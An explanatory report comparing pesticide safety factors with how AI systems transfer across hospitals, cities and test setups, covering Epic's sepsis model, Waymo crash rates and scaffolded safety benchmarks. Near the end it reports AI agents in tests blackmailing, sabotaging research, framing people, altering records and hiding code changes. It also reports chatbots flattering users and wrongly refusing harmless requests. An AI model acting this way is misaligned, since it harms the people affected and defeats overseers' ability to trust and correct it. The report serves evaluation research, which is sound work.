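A larger safety factor can compensate for exposure forecasts that are consistently too low, because it lowers the limit and a manufacturer then has to propose smaller doses or wider unsprayed strips to get approval. If real concentrations were always three times the prediction, an extra factor of 3 would be enough. It would not help with spills or farmyard drains, as Schriever and colleagues point out, because these don't depend on the approved instructions. A better model corrects the forecast directly, and an EFSA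 group is extending the current model from a single year of weather to 20.

The EU considers the combined toxicity of ingredients in the same product, but not of different products that farmers spray in one season or on neighbouring fields. Suppose a stream contains five pesticides, each at one hundredth of the concentration that immobilises half the water fleas. If their effects add up, the mixture is at one twentieth of the concentration that would do so, and the safety margin is 20 instead of 100. An extra safety factor of 5 would restore the margin, so a larger factor would have fixed much of this problem, but it would be too strict where farmers use one product and too lax where they use 20.

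Heat or a shortage of oxygen can make an animal more sensitive to a pesticide. A safety factor could account for this if researchers knew roughly how much the sensitivity increases, and Schäfer and colleagues want assessments to include such combinations. But a safety factor for pesticides can't address other damage to a stream, such as a straightened channel or excess phosphorus. Where those are the main problem, even a complete ban on pesticides would leave the stream in poor condition.

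A stricter limit sometimes prevents indirect effects too, since protecting mayflies also protects the trout that eat them. But toxicity tests don't cover some indirect effects at all. Schäfer and colleagues describe a weedkiller that destroyed the plants on a bank, which then eroded, and the soil carried older pesticides into a lake. A larger safety factor on a toxicity test with lake animals would have helped only by luck. In fields, weedkillers also deprive insects of food by killing weeds, as they are meant to. Schriever and colleagues reply that ploughing and harrowing remove the same plants and have side effects of their own.

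A larger safety factor would have given some protection while regulators caught up with new evidence, as with the pesticides whose limits later fell, but it would have been an expensive substitute for reassessing them promptly. The neonicotinoids also show that an old method can be far off for a new type of chemical. Brock and Van Wijngaarden recommend rechecking the first tier for each new type, with a mesocosm study if there are no data on similar chemicals.

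Tenfold larger factors would probably have reduced the harm from mixtures and from moderately wrong forecasts. They would have done little about wastewater or damaged habitat, and they would not have corrected neonicotinoid limits that were thousands of times too high. They would also have made organophosphate limits ten times stricter, when those limits were already far lower than the mesocosm results showed was necessary.

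### Monitoring after approval

Most of these failures don't show up in a pesticide's application for approval. Schäfer and colleagues want regulators to monitor both chemicals and wildlife once a pesticide is on the market, and to run field experiments that separate its effects from those of other stressors. Routine water monitoring misses many pesticides that exceed their thresholds. In one comparison, monitoring that followed EU water law found 11 such pesticides, at 35% of sites, while more comprehensive monitoring found 39, at 81% of sites. Routine programmes test for few pesticides, tend to miss short peaks in concentration and can leave out the small streams beside fields.

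Schriever and colleagues respond that regulators can already order monitoring. They prefer studies of a specific question, arguing that broad monitoring can't easily distinguish a pesticide's effects from those of weather, food or predators. In one such study, researchers used automatic samplers at four sites for four years to test whether strips of vegetation kept a weedkiller out of streams. In another, researchers counted birds over six years in orchards with and without the insecticide chlorpyrifos, and no species declined after repeated spraying. A large study of bees near oilseed rape treated with clothianidin also found no harm, though critics said it could have missed small effects.

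Better records of pesticide use would help both sides. Schriever and colleagues object that Liess's team did not know what farmers upstream had sprayed, or when, and so could not tell whether the forecast was wrong or farmers had misused the pesticides. The criticism is fair, and it is also a reason to require farmers to share these records with researchers.

Some critics of the current system would approve a new pesticide only in selected areas at first, then extend its use if monitoring finds no harm. Schriever and colleagues object that no single area is the worst case for every risk. For example, a pesticide will not build up most in the soil where rain quickly washes it into streams. Regulators could address this by choosing several areas with different risks.

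## How have AI systems fared when moved to a new hospital or city?

Medical AI systems usually lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and a few lose most of it. Waymo's driverless taxis have so far had similar injury crash rates in five American cities. Researchers have measured both kinds of system at several sites, so these cases are the closest AI equivalent to applying a safety limit set for one river to another river.

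### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 76–83%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who gets sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would give 50%.

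*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Of every 1,000 stays, about 70 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in nearly 200 stays, but only 12% of those alerts were correct, so it caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and missed the other two-thirds.

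The change of hospital explains only part of this gap, perhaps a small part. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the official one and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, which helped it flag patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

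Outside tests of this version found AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, Epic's own best figure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 82–92%, compared with the 83–86% that Epic had reported. The old version's AUC at the same four systems was 65–84%.

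| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

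The AUC carried over fairly well, but the alert threshold did not. On a scale of 0 to 100, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every score at a new hospital were ten points higher, the AUC would stay the same, but many more healthy patients would trigger alerts at the same threshold.

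Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. It did worst at Michigan and Oregon, where cases are more complicated and more of the sepsis began after admission. The high AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth may also slightly overstate the model's performance. Half of all visits there lasted about five hours or less, and patients well enough to go home the same day are probably easy to rank as low risk.

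Hospital routines also affected the model's performance, because it can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals run that test faster than others. Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory, although doctors may have recognised many of them without the model.

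All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so nobody can tell from this study how well it would do untuned.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that detects this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Lighting, image quality and the clinics' workflow were bigger obstacles than the system's accuracy in the laboratory. Pupils shrink in a bright room, for example, which can leave a photograph too dark to grade.

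If a system catches 95% of the disease in photographs it can read but can't read 20% of photographs, it catches only 76% of all disease. The outcome for the remaining patients depends on whether they can get to a specialist, which no test on clear photographs would measure.

The system still read usable images accurately in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial of 7,651 patients in the national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unreadable photographs or poor eyesight, so the demand for specialists depended on more than how well the system recognised disease.

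### How large is the usual drop?

In most recent comparisons, performance drops only slightly after a move, but some drops are large, and there are too few good studies to give a typical figure. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, covers six models tested on both the original hospital's data and outside data. All six did worse on the outside data. AUC and overall accuracy were only slightly lower, and the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy people whom a system correctly clears. For example, the specificity of a fracture detector developed on younger patients fell a lot when one team tested it on older patients. These results, like Epic's alert thresholds, suggest that moving a model often harms its yes-or-no decisions more than its ranking of patients.

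According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, AI systems that read heart tracings perform substantially worse when moved to a new institution, though the size of the drop varies. The paper attributes the drop partly to differences in equipment and in how common a disease is.

The size of the drop can also depend on the direction of the move. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* trained a model at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The Beth Israel Deaconess model did about as well at Massachusetts General as in tests within a hospital, but the Massachusetts General model did significantly worse at Beth Israel. A single measure of how much the two hospitals differ would be the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted both results.

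Most developers never find out how their models would perform elsewhere. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* examined 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, and only 21 included a test on data from another place or an independent group of patients. In 136, the reviewers could not identify any independent test. Models that are tested independently may be better than average, because developers who expect a poor result have little reason to run such a test.

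### When accuracy in one place predicts accuracy in another

A drop is less of a problem if testers can predict it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested each on familiar data and on data from a changed setting. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell close to a straight line:

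probit(new accuracy) = a + b × probit(familiar accuracy)

The probit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Suppose one model scores 80% on familiar photographs and 70% on new ones, and another scores 95% and 88%. On the probit scale, the line through these two models has slope b = 0.81 and intercept a = −0.16, and it predicts that a third model with 90% on familiar photographs will score about 81% on new ones. To draw the line, the tester needs examples from the new setting with known correct answers, but can then use the line to predict the scores of models not yet tested there.

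The fit was very good in many cases. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on a re-creation of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The fit was much looser for recognising animals in photographs from new camera locations, where models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others. A line fitted to one type of model may therefore not fit another.

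AI models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides of breast cancer tissue scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models evidently relied on details that changed. Varying the training images reduced the spread in scores but did not eliminate it.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can even reverse, so that models that are more accurate in the familiar setting do worse in the new one. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model may use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which does little harm until those features change.

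A line that fits well therefore helps a hospital choose between similar models, but it can't replace local data. The tissue slides were the case closest to a hospital's own decision, and there the score on familiar data was almost useless. These lines also describe average accuracy, so they may not hold for rare, severe errors.

### Driverless cars in five cities

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed and approved to drive in, such as particular roads, speeds, areas and weather. A car approved for dry city streets may be unsafe on an icy motorway. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo analyses the risks specific to a domain before deciding whether its cars are ready for it.

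Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
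| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate carried over between cities better than its advantage over human drivers did. Its rate in the worst city was 1.7 times its rate in the best, while the human rate varied by a factor of 3.4. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo there. The actual rate was 0.86, much closer to Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67.

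To compare its cars with human drivers in the same places, Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then reweights the human rate by where its own cars drive, much as a chatbot tester can reweight results by type of user. Denser areas generally have higher crash rates, so without this step a fleet that drives mostly downtown could look worse than the city's average driver while being safer than people driving on the same streets. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day.

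Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, its overall advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. That is still large, but underreporting may vary between cities, which makes comparisons of the cities' percentages less certain.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar overall result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. By city, reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The San Francisco figure is far below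 Waymo's 90%, but the two figures cover different crashes and years, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Waymo's advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo analysis that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the latest 82%. But the advantage varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions, so a city with more front-to-rear collisions would probably gain less.

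Some cities have too little data on the worst crashes to draw firm conclusions. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, but drivers no safer than average would also have had none about 15% of the time. A count of zero is much stronger evidence in Los Angeles, where the expected number was 10.

### Predicting a new city from old ones

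An insurer has to set a price before a new city has any crash record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a method that insurers have used for decades:

Estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate across cities

Z, the weight given to a city's own crash rate, rises as the city's record grows and as the real differences between cities get larger. If a city has 8 crashes per million miles, the average across cities is 5, and Z is 0.4, the city's estimated rate is 6.2. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang calculated weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate still came from the shared average.

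A city with no record gets a Z of zero, and a plain average of the other cities ignores how closely each one resembles it. Jang therefore trained a model to measure similarity from road layouts, pedestrian numbers, land use and crashes by human drivers. Distance is a poor measure of similarity, because downtown Phoenix is more like downtown Austin than like its own suburbs. But Jang estimates that detecting whether the similarity measure improves predictions would require data from about twelve cities.

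With the usual statistical assumptions, Jang's predictions for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang assumed smaller differences between cities. The resulting narrower predictions depend partly on that assumption, and four cities provide little data to test it. Software updates also make prediction harder, because last year's crash record belongs to a version of the system that may no longer be on the road.

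### What made transfer work

Waymo can keep its cars out of conditions it hasn't tested. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the cars' record there is little evidence of how they would drive in Boston in January, but Waymo can wait for better evidence before driving there. Medical systems also have limits, which leave some patients without a result. Epic's model gives no usable score to some patients in their first hour, and the Thai system could not grade poor photographs. These limits protect such patients only if someone else looks after them.

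It also helped that injuries and airbag deployments are fairly easy to count, and that US regulators require companies to report them. Regulators don't require mileage reports, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Sepsis is harder to measure. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the alert then appears correct because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new version arrived.

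Waymo tests locally in stages before a full launch. It has sent small fleets on "road trips" to places with different driving habits and conditions (Waymo, 2023). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers also run new software through simulated near-collisions chosen for the new domain, and check which scenarios carry over from earlier domains and which they need to create. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company on twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates. In Miami, cars began driving empty in November 2025, before the service opened to the public, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). These accounts all come from Waymo, and the crash data can't show which steps mattered most.

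Hospitals could do something similar by running a model silently, so that it scores patients without alerting anyone, but Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals introduce such tools without any local test. The test can be short. MetroHealth sees about 100 sepsis cases in three weeks, enough to estimate the share that a model catches to within about 10 percentage points. Rare harms are much harder to test locally. If human drivers cause 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 15 million miles without one for the company to be 95% confident that they do better. No company can drive that far in a new city before opening there, so it has to rely on simulation and its record elsewhere to assess the risk of the worst crashes.

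## How much do a language model's safety scores change with setup and user?

Chatbots leave fewer records that researchers can compare between places than sepsis cases and car crashes do, so researchers often repeat a test and change one thing, such as the software around the model or the user's tone. These changes can move a safety score by 5 to 30 percentage points, and the same change can make one model safer and another less safe.

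### The same questions in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether a model's safety scores hold once the model runs inside a scaffold. The experiment used six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026, and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 800 | Choosing the answer the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none |
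| Truthfulness | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions |
| Refusals | 500 | Helping with 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 harmful ones |
| Flattery | 500 | Not giving in to the opinion the user has stated |

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model works in steps and can use tools between them. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each one in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

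Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when the models answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct answering did. ReAct and the critic stayed within 2 points of the direct score, the margin Gringras had set in advance for calling a difference negligible.

The ReAct result is weak evidence about real agents. The ReAct setup had just a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. An agent that browses the web or sends emails differs much more from a chatbot than the ReAct setup did.

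### What the averages hide

Map-reduce's loss of 7.3 points combines very different results. Map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score by 19.3 points and the bias score by about 8, raised the refusal score by 8.4, and hardly changed the flattery score.

A model can score as safer on this benchmark by refusing less of everything, because three quarters of the requests are harmless. GPT-5.2 improved when it used map-reduce instead of answering directly, wrongly refusing 37.1% of harmless requests rather than 57.1%. But under the same change, Llama 4 refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

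The flattery results differ most between models. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model did not flatter the user:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
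| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The average change is close to zero because Llama 4's gain cancels Opus's loss. Someone choosing between these two models would see a 38-point gap in their direct scores but only a 2.4-point gap with map-reduce.

Gringras suggests that the split arises because a model sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into the parts when it breaks up a question. Opus did this for half of the questions and Llama 4 for a quarter. Opus avoided flattery in 46% of cases when it left these details out and in 19% when it included them. Gringras found this correlation after the experiment, and the questions where a model copies the details may be harder to begin with.

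Although the critic's average effect was near zero, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contains the answer. A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were responsible. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only how strictly the instructions told the model to look for bias. The strictest version lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, and models more often answered "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's truthfulness score, by up to 18.7 points.

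Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can matter more than this suggests, because the 0.5% counts only the part of a scaffold's effect that is the same for every model and benchmark. For example, a scaffold that made half the models 20 points safer and the other half 20 points less safe would explain 0% of the variation by this measure.

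A single combined safety score for each model would have the same weakness. Gringras estimated its reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether the score is useless or quite good.

### How a scaffold lost the answer options

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the choices from the intermediate calls. Suppose a question describes two people, asks which of them was forgetful, and offers three answers. The model might split this into "What does the passage say about each person?" and "Is there evidence of forgetfulness?" The calls that answer these parts receive neither the original question nor its options. The final call receives both, but has to choose an option using answers that were produced without them.

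Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that worked on parts of questions.

Including the answer options in every map-reduce call recovered much of the lost safety score for most models. On 200 bias and truthfulness questions, Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when every call included the options. Opus therefore recovered 91% of its loss, compared with 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The revised prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have caused some of the improvement. The experiment left out the flattery questions, so it can't explain why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on those.

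Part of the 7.3-point loss therefore comes from giving multiple-choice tests to a scaffold that drops the answer options. That part wouldn't apply to a company whose users ask open questions. But the same scaffold might also drop a patient's allergy from a long message, so the company should check which details reach each call.

Scaffolds with the same name can affect a model's safety scores differently. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building AI applications, has a version of map-reduce in which every call also includes the original question. On the same 50 bias questions, the same model's score fell 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. These figures are rough because there were only 50 questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a result from one map-reduce scaffold may not hold for another.

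### Multiple choice or open answers

Gringras then compared formats directly by giving five models 220 questions both with answer options and without them:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

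The models scored higher on safety but lower on knowledge with open answers than with multiple choice. The format also changed which model scored better on flattery: GPT-5.2 led with multiple choice (57% to Opus's 42%), while Opus led with open answers (75% to GPT-5.2's 60%). A buyer who compared the models in only one format could pick the wrong one for how people will use it.

The scoring changed along with the format, so these differences don't show that the models behaved 5 to 20 points more safely. A simple program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge assessed the open ones. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its open answers and the judge wrongly passes one in six of those. The judge's errors would raise the model's score from 40% to 50%.

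Another AI check of 30 open answers on bias found no sign of a lenient judge, but the sample was small and left out flattery, where the difference was largest. A much better check would be to have people score the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

How refusals were scored also affected the results. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, and Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five secondary findings. For example, the measured rate at which information leaked between calls was 39.3% with the keyword method and 4.4% with the AI judge.

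Opus helped build the software that ran the experiment, which could have biased the results in its favour. With Opus excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowered the average score by 5.6 points. The study covers bias, truthfulness, refusals and flattery, and its results may not hold for more dangerous behaviour such as sabotage or help with weapons.

### What the tester knows about the user

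In Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, the effect of showing the judge a user's profile depended on the topic as well as the user's vulnerability. For moderately vulnerable users, financial advice scored about the same with or without the profile, but health advice scored about a point lower on the seven-point scale when the judge could see it. A fixed correction for missing user information would therefore be wrong for at least one of these topics.

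Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which of 14 personal facts they would mention, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They used the answers to choose which facts to add to the questions. With five facts added, the safety score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given by a judge who knew nothing about the user.

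Users' and professionals' top five facts had 4.5 in common on average for health and 3.75 for finance, so the remaining gap was not due to people mentioning the wrong facts. Five facts may be too few to describe someone with several problems at once. But the study used single questions, and a chatbot that asked follow-up questions might do better. People may also disclose more or less than they say they would.

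### Phrasing and tone

How much a model flatters a user depends on how the user phrases a question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which models flattered users more when they stated a view than when they asked about it, and most when they stated it with conviction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which just asking "are you sure?" made models change an average of 46% of their classifications across ten models and seven tasks.

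A benchmark of neutral questions will therefore understate flattery toward users with firm opinions. If a company knows how its users write, it can measure flattery separately for questions, statements and convictions, then reweight the results to match. It has to do this for each model, since models may react differently.

The tone a developer gives a model can matter as much as the user's tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports the experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which five models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. This is worrying for companionship apps, where sad users are probably more common than in a general test.

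*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a model different personas and tested them on 1,591 personal disputes, each told once from each side. The model told both sides they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of disputes with its ordinary persona, 40.7% with a "soft" persona, and 19.4% with an "objective" one. Accuracy on neutral exam questions was similar for every persona, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the change.

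Researchers disagree about whether warmth itself causes the errors. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, from October 2026, rejects that explanation in its title. If something else in the training causes them, developers could fix it and keep the warm tone. Either way, a company that changes a model's tone should repeat its safety tests.

### Access route and test software

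Testers often reach a model through a developer interface, while the public uses an app or website that may add its own instructions and filters. This difference led to a dispute before the US midterm elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT.

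Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. Voting information can change from week to week, so asking the same questions through the website and the developer interface on the same day would show how much the interface affects the error rate.

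How testers access a model can determine which model answers. In Gringras's experiment, 2,000 flattery questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gringras excluded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro also gave unreadable multiple-choice answers 3.0% of the time through one service, which limited reply length, and 0.6% of the time through two others. Gringras counted these as unsafe, so the choice of service alone could lower a safety score by about 2 points.

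The software used to run a test can have much larger effects on measured ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The standard software makes it easier to compare models, while the adapted software comes closer to showing what this model can do. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the one that matters, because a determined user can adapt the software too.

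In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected many cases in which the test setup changed an agent's score. Adding a missing tool often raised the score by more than 10%. In tests of computer hacking, agents kept improving as testers let them generate more text, so a tester who sets a low limit could wrongly conclude that a model is harmless.

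Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the record of what an agent did as well as its final score. They did this for a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50% how reliably leading agents could complete the same task five times. The records also revealed failures that the scores didn't show. An agent that does something dangerous, such as deleting a customer's files, gets the same score of zero as one that fails because of a harmless typing error.

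### When developers train on the test

A developer can also improve a safety score by training the model on cases that resemble the test, but the score then becomes a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

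They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

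Broader training carried over better than training on test-like cases. In one set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best on the separate audits. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

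The advice result is good evidence that safety training can carry over, because giving advice in a chat is very different from acting as an agent with tools. But the quality of the examples mattered. Without a final step where Claude rewrote the answers to fit the principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

OpenAI's results are mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs changed behaviour in tests close to the training material but not in tests of agents. Documents about badly behaved AIs led to similar scores on chat tests. In other work, OpenAI rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness and similar traits in realistic situations, and scores improved on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks that differed from the training. The two companies used different models and training material, so it is unclear why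 documents helped in one case and not in the other.

Training can improve a model's behavior on one safety test and still leave problems in other settings. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its researchers tried other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. A low score on a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence of safety once developers have worked to lower it, especially if nobody has run tests that the developers did not have in mind.

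### What the benchmarks leave out

Standard tests leave out many features of real use. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders check whether 16 benchmarks score eight such features, including how a model handles unclear requests and whether it keeps track of what a user said earlier. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating how certain the model is. Only one scored whether the model lets the user steer how it works, and it did so only partly.

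Using real conversations as test material doesn't guarantee better coverage. The benchmark WildBench draws on more than a million conversations between people and chatbots, but it scores one reply at a time, so it can't measure whether a model corrects a misunderstanding three messages later.

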